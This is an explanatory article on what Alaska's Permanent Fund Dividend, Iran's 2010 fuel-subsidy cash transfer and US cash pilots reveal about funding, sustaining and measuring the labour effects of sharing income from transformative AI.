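# Evidence from resource dividends on sharing income from advanced AI

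## What a resource dividend is and which cases supply the evidence

A resource dividend is a regular cash payment that a government makes to all or nearly all residents, funded by a publicly owned resource or by a fund built on one. The best-known example is Alaska, which has paid residents yearly since 1982 from an investment fund built on oil revenue. Iran started a much larger monthly payment in 2010, when the government raised domestic fuel prices and returned most of the proceeds as cash. Economists study both cases because whole populations rarely receive unearned income. More recently, people who expect artificial intelligence to produce great wealth with few workers have turned to the same two cases.

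Resource dividends are relevant to AI because income from AI may resemble income from oil. An oil field can bring in a great deal of money while employing few people, so most households never receive that money as wages, and someone has to decide who owns it. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, could put a whole country in that position. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, define it more strictly, as machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work. They expect labour's share of income to fall, and returns to shift towards the owners of capital, as AI approaches that point, though they accept that people may go on paying for some kinds of human work. The online essay *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI that can replace human labour is more like coal or oil than the plough, because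 developing it takes immense capital, a handful of companies and states will probably control it, and whoever collects the income will have little need of workers.

The analogy between oil and AI is weakest on ownership. Alaska collects royalties on its oil, a share of the value that producers pay to the owner. AI companies own their models, so a government that wanted a stake would have to buy one or obtain it through taxes or legislation. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026), US senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI is still a public resource because companies trained it on the accumulated writing and knowledge of humanity, and he cited Alaska as a precedent. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) is more cautious. It concedes that petroleum rents are not AI rents, and adds that a company can shift AI income between countries through its licensing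 and cloud contracts, whereas an oil field cannot be moved.

### Rents, funds and basic incomes

A resource rent is the income from a resource beyond what it costs to produce, where the cost includes a normal return on investment. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70, and finding, pumping and shipping it costs $45, including the profit investors require. The remaining $25 is rent. A government could take all of it and the company would still have reason to drill, which is why Korinek and Lockwood say that taxing rents causes no loss of efficiency. But rent is hard to measure. A company that strikes oil after nine dry wells may look very profitable when its profit only compensates it for the risk it took, and the same problem would arise with an AI company that succeeded where its rivals went bankrupt.

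Segal (2011), in *Resource Rents, Redistribution, and Halving Global Poverty*, used the term "resource dividend" for a proposal that every country give its resource rents directly to citizens, with no conditions. He estimated that if every developing country had done so between 2000 and 2006, the number of people living on less than a dollar a day would have fallen by 27% to 66%, depending on the year and the assumptions. No government has distributed all its resource rents this way. Alaska, for example, put only part of its oil revenue into a fund and pays out part of the fund's investment earnings.

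Such a fund is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a government owns. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes its basic job as holding and investing government savings for the current and future needs of citizens. That job does not require payments to individuals. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders values at more than $2 trillion, supports public spending but does not pay individuals. Alaska's fund, which Schena values at $91 billion, supports public spending and also pays individuals. It has paid out $51.4 billion since 1977 for dividends and state services combined, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

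A universal basic income is cash paid regularly to every individual, with no work or income test. Writers disagree about whether it must be enough to live on. The definition in *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a review of American research by the University of Chicago Urban Labs, includes an amount equal to the basic cost of living. Karshenas and Tabatabai (2019), in *Universal Basic Income by Default*, say that a typical scheme need not cover basic needs. Alaska has had a small basic income for more than forty years under the looser definition, but no country in this evidence has ever had one that meets the stricter definition.

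### Alaska, Iran and the pilots

Anyone who has lived in Alaska for at least twelve months can generally claim the Permanent Fund Dividend. Children receive their own payment, and refugees and permanent residents who are not US citizens also qualify, but people imprisoned for a felony during the previous year do not. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022), the main study of the dividend's effect on employment, describes these rules. The amount has ranged from $331 in 1984 to more than $3,200 in 2022. It is $1,200 for 2026, including $200 of energy relief (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026) reported that more than 600,000 people were due to receive it.

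Alaska's 2026 payment comes to only about 1.5% of the state's average personal income, which was $80,175 a head in 2025, according to federal data compiled by the Iowa Legislature. But a family collects several payments. Jones and Marinescu put the average family's dividend at about $3,900 a year, or about $119,000 in present value over a lifetime. Fortune (2025) found that some Alaskans spend theirs on tyres or a winter holiday, while others depend on it to meet very high prices for groceries and fuel.

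Iran's payment was far larger relative to recipients' incomes. From December 2010, the government deposited 455,000 rials a month (then worth $45) per person into the bank accounts of household heads. In the first months, the payments equaled 28% of income for a median-income household of four. The rial amount stayed the same for years while prices rose.

Karshenas and Tabatabai compare Iran's scheme to a carbon tax whose proceeds go back to the public. They do not regard it as resource financing, because the money came mainly from higher energy prices at home and not from oil exports. There is still a reasonable case for calling the payment a resource dividend in a wider sense. Before the reform, Iranians bought petrol at the equivalent of ten US cents a litre, and a government that sells its own oil products so far below the export price is already giving oil wealth away, mostly to people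 who drive. The reform replaced part of that subsidy with cash. The difference from an ordinary resource dividend is that households gave up cheap fuel to get it.

The rest of the evidence comes from cash pilots, which are temporary programmes that pay unconditional cash to a selected group so that researchers can study the effects. There have been more than 150 in the United States alone, according to the Urban Labs review. Two stand out for their design. The OpenResearch study paid $1,000 a month for three years to adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, and gave a control group $50 a month. A programme in Compton, California, paid 695 households an average of $500 a month for two years and compared them with 1,402 households that received nothing from it.

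| Case | Who receives it | Size relative to income | How long | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Nearly every resident, children included | $1,200 in 2026, about 1.5% of average income per person | Yearly since 1982 | The state, from a fund built on oil revenue |
| Iran | Nearly everyone, through household heads | $45 a month per person at the start, 28% of median income for a household of four | Monthly from December 2010, with inflation eroding the value | Mainly energy users, through higher prices |
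| OpenResearch pilot | Selected adults aged 21 to 40 in two states | $12,000 a year, over 15% of average US income per person | Three years | Outside money, which two non-profits paid out |
| Compton pilot | 695 households | About $6,000 a year, roughly a sixth of what control households spent | Two years | Outside money |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because each row uses a different benchmark. The OpenResearch recipients had low incomes, so the payment was a larger share of their budgets than the comparison with the national average suggests. Still, the table shows that nobody has yet paid a whole population a large sum that kept its value for decades, which is what most plans for sharing AI wealth propose.

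### How a payment can change an economy

The income effect is the change in how much people work because they have more money, with pay per hour unchanged. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, or $40,000, and the government starts paying them $4,000 a year. They still earn $20 for each hour of work, but they need the money less. Jones and Marinescu summarise earlier research in rich countries as showing an income effect of about −0.1, meaning that 10% more unearned income reduces earned income by roughly 1%. If a payment worth a tenth of this worker's pay has that effect, they work 20 fewer hours a year and earn $400 less, but their total income still rises to $43,600.

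A universal dividend directly affects the decision to work only by raising people's income. A negative income tax, which several American experiments tested around 1970, also reduces the gain from each extra hour of work, because it pays less as a household earns more.

Economy-wide effects are changes in jobs, wages or prices that arise because many people receive and spend money at once. In a town of 10,000 people, half of them workers earning $40,000 a year, a $1,000 payment to every resident would total $10 million. If residents spend $6 million of it in local shops, restaurants and building trades, and each $100,000 of sales supports one job, local employers will want 60 more workers. If each worker also works less, giving up ten cents of earnings for every dollar received, the 5,000 workers will together earn $500,000 less, equivalent to the hours of about a dozen full-time jobs. Employment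 may well rise if the town has people looking for work. If it has none, employers will bid up wages, landlords will raise rents, and higher prices will offset part of the $1,000.

If the town had raised the $10 million by taxing its own residents, most of the extra spending would not have happened. Alaska is close to the original example, because its fund invests broadly and the yearly amount, as Jones and Marinescu point out, has little to do with how the local economy is doing. Iran is closer to the town that taxes itself, because its households received cash and faced much higher energy bills in the same month.

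### What researchers can learn from a pilot and from a whole population

The strength of a pilot is its control group. When a lottery decides who gets the cash, the two groups are alike on average, so any later difference in their working hours must come from the money or from chance. But Urban Labs notes that many pilots began without a comparison group, most had fewer than 1,000 people across both groups, and those relying on surveys have trouble when the control group answers less often than the recipients do.

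Even a flawless pilot has two limits. Compton's payments came to about $350,000 a month across an entire city, far too little to change rents or wages, so the experiment could measure the income effect but not economy-wide effects. Recipients also knew that the payments would stop, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone with three years of payments may keep a job that they would leave if the payments were permanent, or may use the three years to study or care for a child because the chance will not come again.

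Other designs either cover a whole population or run indefinitely, but not both. One of the income experiments of the 1970s covered an entire municipality, but those experiments generally lasted three to five years. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has shared casino profits with its members since 1996 with no end date, but its members are a small part of the regional population.

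When everyone in a state receives the money, economy-wide effects can appear, but there is no unpaid group within the state to serve as a control. Jones and Marinescu therefore compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, a technique called the synthetic control method. They chose the weights so that the average resembled Alaska as closely as possible before the dividend began, in employment, industries, and the age and education of its people. The estimated effect is the gap between Alaska and this average after the dividend began. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, they repeated the exercise for every other state and for other years, as if each had started a dividend, and checked how often a gap of that size appeared.

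The method depends on how closely the blend of other states matches Alaska. For employment and part-time work, the two outcomes Jones and Marinescu focused on, Alaska's match was better than those available for at least 68% of other states, which is decent but leaves room for doubt. Alaska's oil boom also began only a few years before the first dividend, so a blend of states without such a boom could easily give a wrong estimate of how Alaska would have fared in the 1980s without the dividend.

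Iran's payment is harder to study. About 80% of the population received it at first, so researchers could briefly compare recipients with people still outside the scheme before coverage became nearly complete. International sanctions tightened within a year of the launch, and output and the currency later collapsed. Most studies therefore cover only the first year, so they measure the response to a new payment better than the response to one that people have come to count on.

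Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, suspects that the full effects of a large, indefinite basic income may be impossible to know until a country tries one. That seems right, but existing cases can still narrow the range of plausible answers about work, prices, political survival and citizen leverage.

Both pilots and population-wide payments can show how a dividend affects work. The American pilots provide little evidence about prices because, as in Compton, they paid too small a share of residents to affect the local economy. Only Alaska and Iran provide evidence on whether a dividend can survive politically, because a pilot has an end date from the start and no legislature has to choose each year between paying it and funding schools.

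Citizen leverage is the power of ordinary people to make a government respond, through taxes, work, votes or protest. The worry is that citizens lose this leverage in a rentier state, which lives mainly on resource income and so depends little on taxing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the worry to AI, arguing that if AI systems come to generate much of a state's revenue, the state has less reason to invest in its people, and one of the main drivers of democratic participation weakens. A dividend might give every resident a personal reason to watch what the government does with the money, or it might leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs anything from them.

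No experiment can settle this, and the success stories are hard to interpret. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with a capable and fairly honest civil service, before it found oil. Alaska was already a state within an established democracy. Good institutions may explain both why these places managed their oil money well and why their citizens kept control of government.

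## How Alaska and Iran turned a public resource into payments

Alaska funded its payments by saving oil money, and Iran did so by raising fuel prices. These methods differ in how much a government can pay at the start and in what can make the money run out later.

### Alaska's savings

In 1969, Alaska auctioned drilling rights around Prudhoe Bay, on its Arctic coast, and oil companies paid the state about $900 million, several times its yearly budget. By the mid-1970s the legislature had spent nearly all of it, and the pipeline that would carry the first oil to market was still under construction. Many Alaskans expected the legislature to spend the oil royalties too.

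In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to save some of the state's mineral revenue. This took an amendment because the constitution restricted the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose. According to the ballot summary, reproduced by the Alaskan public policy group Commonwealth North (2026), at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar payments would go into a permanent fund, and the state could use the principal only for investments that produce income. The income would go to the general fund, which pays for ordinary public services, unless a later law provided otherwise.

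The summary did not mention a dividend. The legislature created the dividend afterwards by ordinary law, so it can change the amount without asking voters. The 25% rule does not cover oil taxes, which the state can spend as it likes.

The Alaska Permanent Fund began with a deposit of $734,000 in February 1977, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). On 30 June 2026 it held an audited $91.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). That is about $153,000 for each of the roughly 600,000 people who receive the dividend.

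Alaska's dividend started as oil money, but today it is mostly a return on shares, bonds, buildings and private companies around the world. The accounts in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026) show that mineral royalties have contributed $20.8 billion since the fund began. In the 2026 fiscal year, royalties added $535 million while the fund's investments earned $10.1 billion after costs, so a bad year for stock markets now reduces the fund more than a bad year for oil.

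Alaska's Permanent Fund consists of a principal that the constitution protects and an earnings reserve that the legislature can spend by a simple majority vote with the governor's assent.

| Part of the fund | Value on 30 June 2026 | Can the legislature spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: deposits since 1977 | $59.4 billion | No |
| Principal: gains on assets not yet sold | $14.4 billion | Not until managers sell the assets |
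| Earnings reserve: set aside for the 2027 fiscal year | $4.0 billion | It has already done so |
| Earnings reserve: other realised earnings | $10.6 billion | Yes |
| Earnings reserve: gains on assets not yet sold | $3.5 billion | Not until managers sell the assets |

Profits from investing the principal go to the earnings reserve. If the fund uses principal to buy a share for $100 and later sells it for $150, the $100 stays in the principal and the $50 goes to the reserve. If nothing else were added, the principal would remain at the same number of dollars and slowly lose value as prices rose.

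To prevent this, state law provides for a yearly transfer from the earnings reserve back to the principal, which Alaskans call inflation-proofing. These transfers have added $27.6 billion, more than the royalties have. But the state's lawyers have advised that the transfer needs the legislature's approval each year, and the legislature approved none for 2025 or 2026. With inflation at 2.63%, the 2026 transfer should have been about $1.6 billion. That money remains in the part of the fund that legislators can spend.

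### The dividend formula

Alaskan law still contains a formula for the dividend, which starts from the fund's net income, excluding gains on assets the fund has not sold. In the 2026 fiscal year, the fund's accounting profit was $10.1 billion. About $1.9 billion of that was an increase in the value of assets it still held, so its net income under the formula was $8.2 billion.

Under the statute, which FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income* reproduces, the income available for distribution is 21% of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years. Half of that amount goes to dividends, as a neighbouring section on FindLaw provides. The state then divides the money among everyone who has applied and qualifies:

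Dividend per person = ½ × 21% × (net income over five years) ÷ (number of eligible applicants)

The 21% applies to the fund's total net income over five years. An earlier version of the law referred to "average" net income, which could have made the payment only a fifth as large, and the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to the income of the Alaska permanent fund* (1986) removed the word. 21% of a five-year total is 105% of an average year's income. Residents get half of that amount, or slightly more than half of what the fund earns in an average year.

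The fund's net income was $4.2 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, $5.9 billion in 2025 and $8.2 billion in 2026, a total of $18.25 billion. Taking 21% of that gives $3.83 billion, and half of that is $1.92 billion, or about $3,190 each for 600,000 people. The full formula also counts 2022 and 2023, when the fund made money too, so the dividend would be higher.

Before dividing the money, the state subtracts the cost of running the programme and of late payments from earlier years, and adds whatever was left over from the year before (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Permanent Fund Dividend Statutes and Regulations*, 2021). These adjustments are small compared with the main calculation.

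The formula uses a five-year total of net income to steady the payment. Net income almost doubled between 2024 and 2026, but each year is only one of the five, so the dividend would have changed much less. The formula counts gains only when managers sell assets, so the dividend depends partly on when they sell, even if the fund's total wealth is the same.

The legislature no longer follows this formula. It set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 in a bill, according to the state announcement *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). That is less than a third of what even three years of income would have produced.

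### The 5% limit on withdrawals

In 2018 the legislature changed the rule for taking money out of the fund. Each year it may transfer up to 5% of the fund's average market value from the earnings reserve to the general fund. The dividend now comes out of the general fund, which also pays for schools, prisons and other state services.

The average covers the first five of the previous six fiscal years. Leaving out the latest year lets legislators know the amount well before they write the budget. For the 2027 fiscal year, the average runs from June 2021 to June 2025, when the fund was worth about $80 billion on average. The withdrawal is 5% of that, or $4.0 billion. Because the fund has grown since, this is about 4.3% of what it held in June 2026.

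Averaging also means a crash takes years to reduce the withdrawal. If the fund lost a third of its value tomorrow, the state could still take the $4.0 billion, which would then be about 6.5% of what remained. This protects public services and dividends in a bad year but leaves less money in the fund.

Alaska News reported that the transfer for the 2026 fiscal year was $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of Alaska's unrestricted general revenue. A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs about $600 million, or 15% of the $4.0 billion available for 2027, and the state uses the rest for public services. The old formula would have sent at least $1.9 billion to residents. Both rules are still law, but the law also limits the dividend and the transfer to the general fund to 5% in total, so each dollar paid in dividends reduces the amount available for the general fund by a dollar.

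A 5% withdrawal is sustainable only if the fund earns 5% plus inflation over the long run. Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* reported a return of 5.18% for the year to June 2023, against a goal of 7.97%, and noted that average returns had fallen short over the five years since the rule took effect. Returns have since improved, to 9.35% in 2025 and 12.42% in 2026, but a few strong years cannot show whether 5% is safe for a fund meant to last forever.

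The state could also run short of money while the fund was still large. The legislature calculates the 5% on the whole fund but can take it only from the earnings reserve, which held about a fifth of the total in June 2026. If the fund stopped making profits, the $10.6 billion of uncommitted earnings would cover the withdrawals for two to three years after 2027. The payments would then have to stop, even with more than $59 billion in deposits still in the principal.

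The Petersburg Pilot's *Permanent Fund could run out of spendable money in three years* (2023) put the uncommitted balance at only $4.8 billion in May 2023. Three years later the balance had more than doubled, so the warning did not come true, but that growth depended on investment returns that nobody could have guaranteed.

The fund's trustees want to merge its two parts. In the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2025 APFC Annual Report* (2025), they called for a constitutional amendment creating a single fund with automatic protection against inflation. The state could then make its yearly withdrawal from the whole fund, without the risk of an empty earnings reserve. But the constitution would no longer put the principal completely out of reach, so its protection would depend heavily on how firmly the amendment fixed the yearly limit.

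### Iran's cheap fuel

Economists call cheap fuel like Iran's before 2010 a hidden subsidy because most of the cost is income the government never collects, so it need not appear in the budget as spending. Suppose a country can export petrol for 60 cents a litre but sells it at home for 10 cents. The government gives up 50 cents on every litre, so a household that burns 200 litres a month receives a monthly subsidy of $100.

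Iran's hidden subsidy took the form of low prices for fuel, electricity, water and bread, with over 90% of it going to fuel. Karshenas and Tabatabai report that diesel cost 1.6 cents a litre and that official estimates put the cost of all price subsidies above $100 billion a year. About 70% of the benefit went to 30% of the population.

Part of the cost was direct government spending. Iran could not refine enough petrol for its own drivers, so the government bought petrol abroad and resold it at a loss. This cost about $5 billion in 2007, according to Meskoub (2015), in *Cash transfer as a social policy instrument or a tool of adjustment*. That year a rise in the petrol price from 8 to 11 cents a litre led to riots and attacks on petrol stations. Drivers notice immediately when petrol costs more, but they have no reason to believe they will get any of the money the government saves.

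President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's government proposed in 2008 to raise prices steeply and return much of the proceeds in cash. Officials asked households to report their incomes and assets, and sorted them into three groups. The poorest 40% would receive the most, the next 30% less, and the richest 30% nothing. So many households objected to their classification that the government dropped the groups and declared everyone eligible for the same amount, which made the payment nearly universal.

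Iran's parliament passed the reform in January 2010. The law called for fuel prices to rise over five years to at least 90% of the export price in the Persian Gulf. Up to half of the net proceeds would go to households through cash and other social support. Another 30% would help producers, utilities and public transport adjust, and the government would keep 20%.

Iran's government deposited money in bank accounts for about 60 million people before it raised prices, and released it on 19 December 2010, the day the new prices took effect, according to the Economic Research Forum's *From energy subsidies to universal basic income*. Petrol went up fourfold and diesel ninefold. Many households had never used a bank before, and the banks had to install cash machines in most villages.

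### Why Iran paid out more than it raised

The payment of $45 a month was much larger than parliament had intended. To keep the reform gradual, parliament had limited first-year proceeds to $20 billion, half the $40 billion the government had wanted. Karshenas and Tabatabai estimate that the law implied a payment of at most about $17 a month.

The government got around the limit by waiting until December to raise prices. The limit applied to the whole Iranian year, which begins in March, so the government could raise prices far enough to collect much of a full year's allowance in the last three months and pay it out over the same three months. An allowance of $120 per person, for example, would provide $10 a month over a full year but $40 a month over the final quarter.

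Karshenas and Tabatabai think the government chose the higher payment not only for popularity but also because it believed that $17 a month, about 5% of the minimum wage, would be too little to win support for such large price rises. That is plausible, given what had happened in 2007. But the government could afford the higher amount only if the new prices kept bringing in as much money as it hoped and nearly all of that money went to households.

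Neither condition held. Paying that much to Iran's population of just over 70 million costs about $38 billion a year, almost all of the $40 billion that the government had wanted to raise in the first year. The law set aside no more than half of the proceeds for households. The government had also overestimated how much the higher prices would bring in. Producers and the state budget were supposed to share the other half of the proceeds but received little or nothing.

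Iran's payments came to 6.1% of GDP in the first year. The office that made them ran a deficit of about 1.6% of GDP, so revenue did not cover roughly a quarter of the payments. The government financed the deficit by borrowing from the central bank, which amounts to creating new money and may have added to the inflation that followed.

The reform as a whole may not have lost money. State-owned utilities kept the proceeds from higher electricity, gas and water prices to cover their own losses and pay for investment. Karshenas and Tabatabai cite an estimate that about 90% of the reform's proceeds reached households, which would mean that the state as a whole took in slightly more than it paid out. If that estimate and the 25% deficit are both right, the payments office received only about two-thirds of the new money. The rest stayed elsewhere in the state, and the office borrowed instead of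 claiming it. In that case, part of Iran's mistake was to promise cash from one account while much of the revenue went into others. The figures are rough, but they suggest that the office could have balanced its budget with a smaller payment or a firmer claim on the utilities' revenue.

### Returns on savings and revenue from higher prices

A government can pay large sums immediately by raising prices, but it has to wait if it relies on savings. Alaska saved for five years before it paid its first dividend. Iran paid out 6.1% of GDP in the first year of its payments. Paying that share every year from a fund, at a withdrawal rate of 5%, would take savings of about 122% of GDP. Norway has saved more than that, but it took about three decades and had a great deal of oil for a small population.

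Savings let a government keep making payments without selling the resource. If Alaska's oil ran out, the fund would lose its royalties, a small part of its income, but could keep paying from its investments. Iran built up no assets from the reform, so its payments depended on people continuing to buy energy at the new prices.

Karshenas and Tabatabai see a weakness here that also applies to a basic income funded by carbon taxes. If higher prices lead people to use less fuel, the government collects less. Suppose a country adds 30 cents to the price of a litre and the average person buys 100 litres a month, which raises $30 per person. If people cut their use by a fifth, it raises $24, and a government that has promised each person $30 must get the other $6 from somewhere else.

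This objection is strong for a country that imports its fuel but weaker for an oil exporter. When an Iranian driver buys one litre less, Iran can sell that litre abroad, usually for more. The state as a whole should gain when people save fuel, provided that it can export the oil and that the income reaches the payments office. Iran could not rely on either condition, because international sanctions limited its exports and the office's revenue came from domestic sales.

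Iran's revenue was also vulnerable to a fall in its currency. Suppose the government raises petrol to the equivalent of 40 cents a litre when the export price is 60 cents. If the rial then loses half its value and the price in rials stays the same, petrol sells for the equivalent of 20 cents, and the government gives up 40 cents a litre instead of 20. Something similar happened after 2011, as energy prices drifted back towards their old level relative to other prices. The 2010 law tied fuel prices to export prices, which would have limited the problem if the government had followed it. But the government stopped after the first round of increases, so the subsidy grew back while the payments continued.

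## Effects on work in Alaska and Iran, where nearly everyone was paid

Economists have found no clear evidence that the payments reduced the number of people working in Alaska or Iran, though some Alaskan women appear to work shorter hours. Neither case isolates the effect of a large payment. Alaska's payment is small, and it began during an oil boom. Iran's was large, but energy prices jumped the day it began and tighter sanctions soon followed.

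In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 55% of Alaskans said the dividend had no effect on their work, 21% said it had a positive effect and 16% a negative one. But the state had been paying the dividend for 35 years by then, so few people could know how much they would have worked without it.

### Alaska and a blend of other states

In Jones and Marinescu's synthetic control method, a blend of other states stands in for an Alaska without a dividend. Suppose that before the dividend 64% of Alaskan adults had jobs, against 60% in State A and 70% in State B. A blend of 60% State A and 40% State B also comes to 64%. If 65% of Alaskans have jobs ten years later, and the same blend is at 63%, the estimated effect of the dividend in that year is +2 percentage points. In general:

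Effect in year t = Alaska's rate in year t − (w₁ × State 1's rate + w₂ × State 2's rate + …)

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are never negative, add up to one and stay the same after the dividend begins. The blend for employment consists of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. Its employment rate from 1977 to 1981 was 63.9%, the same as Alaska's.

Between 1982 and 2014, Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the blend of other states. Jones and Marinescu compared this gap with the gaps from 1,836 placebo tests, each with an imaginary dividend in another state or year. About 94% of the tests produced a bigger gap.

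Jones and Marinescu also used the placebo tests to estimate how large an effect the study could have missed. They subtracted each possible effect from Alaska's figures and checked whether the remaining gap would still look ordinary beside the placebo gaps. The effects that passed range from −3.0 to +3.3 percentage points, which is the 95% confidence interval. In a town with 1,000 adults, that means anything from 30 fewer people in work to 33 more.

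The share of adults with part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points higher in Alaska than in its blend, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.2. Before the dividend, 10.3% of Alaskan adults worked part-time, so this is a rise of about 17%. Those with jobs also worked about 0.8 fewer hours a week, though the blend matched Alaska less well on hours and the interval includes zero.

Most of the extra part-time work seems to have come from married women, whose part-time rate rose by 3.5 points. Men's rate rose by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Many of the women were probably their household's second earner, and families often adjust the second earner's hours first when money is less tight. The match for married women was worse than in about two-thirds of the placebo tests, so 3.5 points is a rough figure.

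Jones and Marinescu also tried several other comparisons.

| Comparison | Effect on employment | Effect on part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, with a separate blend for each outcome | +0.1 points (−3.0 to +3.3) | +1.8 points (+0.4 to +3.2) |
| One blend of states for both outcomes | +3.2 points (+0.3 to +6.5) | +1.1 points (−0.6 to +2.8) |
| Blend that also matches oil's share of the economy | More positive than in the main comparison | Closer to zero |
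| Washington State alone | Close to zero | Much closer to zero |
| Longer record, using the 1960 and 1970 censuses | Positive | Not measured, because the definitions differ |

None of these alternatives shows a fall in employment, but the rise in part-time work is smaller in every one that measures it. Subtracting the change in part-time work from the change in employment gives the change in full-time work. Full-time work falls by about 1.7 points (0.1 minus 1.8) in the main comparison, but rises by about 2.1 points (3.2 minus 1.1) with one blend of states for both outcomes. The single blend is the better guide, because the subtraction makes sense only if both figures compare Alaska with the same states. So it is far from certain that Alaskans swapped full-time jobs for part-time ones. Part-time work may instead have risen because some people who would not otherwise have worked took part-time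 jobs.

### How large an effect to expect

The effect of +0.1 points is surprising because earlier research predicts a fall in employment. Jones and Marinescu took their income effect from a study of Swedish lottery winners, in which a prize of $140,000 lowered the chance of having a job by about 2 points. An average Alaskan household's lifetime dividends are worth about $119,000, assuming 79 years of payments and 3% interest, so the income effect alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 points (2 × 119,000 ÷ 140,000).

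Alaskans' spending of the dividend should instead raise employment. The average dividend was $1,495 per person in 2010 dollars. Jones and Marinescu assumed that people spend half of it and that 69% of this spending stays in Alaska, or about $516 each. Research on federal spending has estimated a gain of 1.9 jobs for every $100,000, so the dividend should create about one job for every 100 people, or +1.0 points. A separate method, based on how changes in stock-market wealth affect local employment, gave them the same figure.

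Together, the two effects imply a fall of 0.7 points. Jones and Marinescu prefer the explanation that extra spending cancelled out the income effect, with the spending perhaps having a slightly stronger effect than earlier research implies.

That may be right, but their main result cannot establish it, because the interval from −3.0 to +3.3 contains −0.7 and −1.7 as well as 0.1. If the dividend had created no jobs and had led 17 of every 1,000 adults to stop working, a study this imprecise could still have produced an estimate near zero. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) measured a fall of about four points in the OpenResearch pilot. Alaska's payment is about a third as large, and a proportionally smaller fall would also fit inside the interval.

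Jones and Marinescu looked for more direct evidence by separating industries that sell mainly to local people, such as restaurants and building firms, from those that sell elsewhere, such as manufacturers. If residents spend their dividends nearby, only the local industries should gain customers, while both should lose some workers to the income effect. The results fit this pattern, as employment fell by 4.8 points in the industries that sell elsewhere and hardly changed in the local ones. But the blends for these industries were among the worst matches in the study, and more than 99% of placebo tests had a better match. Jones and Marinescu call the result suggestive, and it deserves little weight.

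Jones and Marinescu argue against the idea that the dividend is too small to change anyone's decision to work. They note that it is worth more over a lifetime than most of the lottery prizes in the Swedish study, 90% of which were $1,400 or less, and that the effect of a prize seemed to grow in proportion to its size. If that also held for dividends, and if the effect of spending grew at the same rate, a payment five times as large would lower employment by 8.5 percentage points through the income effect and raise it by 5.0 through spending. A study like this one could detect the net fall of 3.5 points. But the gain from spending would probably grow more slowly, because employers can fill the extra jobs only while people are available to take them.

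### The oil boom before the first dividend

The national survey that Jones and Marinescu used has separate figures for Alaska only from 1977, which left them five years of data for matching the state with others. These were unusual years in Alaska. Workers completed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977, oil money then poured into the state budget, and in 1980 the legislature abolished an income tax with rates from 3% to 14.5%. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2023), in *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes*, argue that these events make it hard to draw conclusions about the dividend from long-run trends.

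The error could go in either direction. If employment was unusually low just after the pipeline work ended, it would have recovered anyway, and that recovery could hide a fall caused by the dividend. If oil money was holding employment up in those years, a later decline in that money could hide a gain from the dividend. Five years of data are too few to tell which happened, because many different combinations of states would fit such a short period about equally well.

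As a check, Jones and Marinescu treated 1980, the year the tax ended, as the start of the dividend. They found no effect on employment or part-time work, though this test covered only two years. Blends that allowed for people moving to Alaska gave similar results. Jones and Marinescu also cite research finding that oil, if anything, reduced Alaskans' real incomes after 1985, which would make the dividend look worse for employment than it was.

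The best argument for their result is that Alaska's employment rate stayed near the blend's for decades after 1982, and no lasting gap opened when the payments started. If the dividend substantially lowered employment, something else must have raised it by about the same amount and kept doing so through booms and busts. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence. A loss of a percentage point or so would be harder to detect.

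### Work in the months after the payment

Bibler and colleagues avoided the problem of the 1970s by comparing Alaska with itself over time. Almost everyone receives the dividend in October, and its size changes from year to year, mostly with the fund's returns. If the dividend affects work, hours should change more after a large payment than after a small one.

Alaska's economy is very seasonal. Employment is about 15% higher in July and August than in January, compared with less than 5% higher on average in other states. Simply comparing September with November would therefore mix the dividend's effect with the usual seasonal decline. To avoid this, Bibler and colleagues compared how employment changed from late summer to winter in years with large and small dividends. For example, if employment fell by 6 points between August and November in a year with a $1,000 dividend but by only 4 points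 in a year with a $2,000 dividend, the extra $1,000 would appear to have raised November employment by 2 points.

One study used monthly survey data from 1994 to 2017 on citizens aged 20 to 55 who were heads of households or their spouses. For each extra $1,000 paid per person, the share of men in work rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 87%, but the increase faded by January. The share of women in work did not change, but employed women worked about 1.26 fewer hours a week until February.

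An employed woman who works 1.26 fewer hours a week for five months works about 27 fewer hours in total. At $20 an hour, she gives up $540, while a family of four receives an extra $4,000. Women with a child aged five or under reduced their hours by more than 2.1 a week, and some stopped working altogether. Bibler and colleagues note that this time may help the children, a benefit that labour statistics do not measure.

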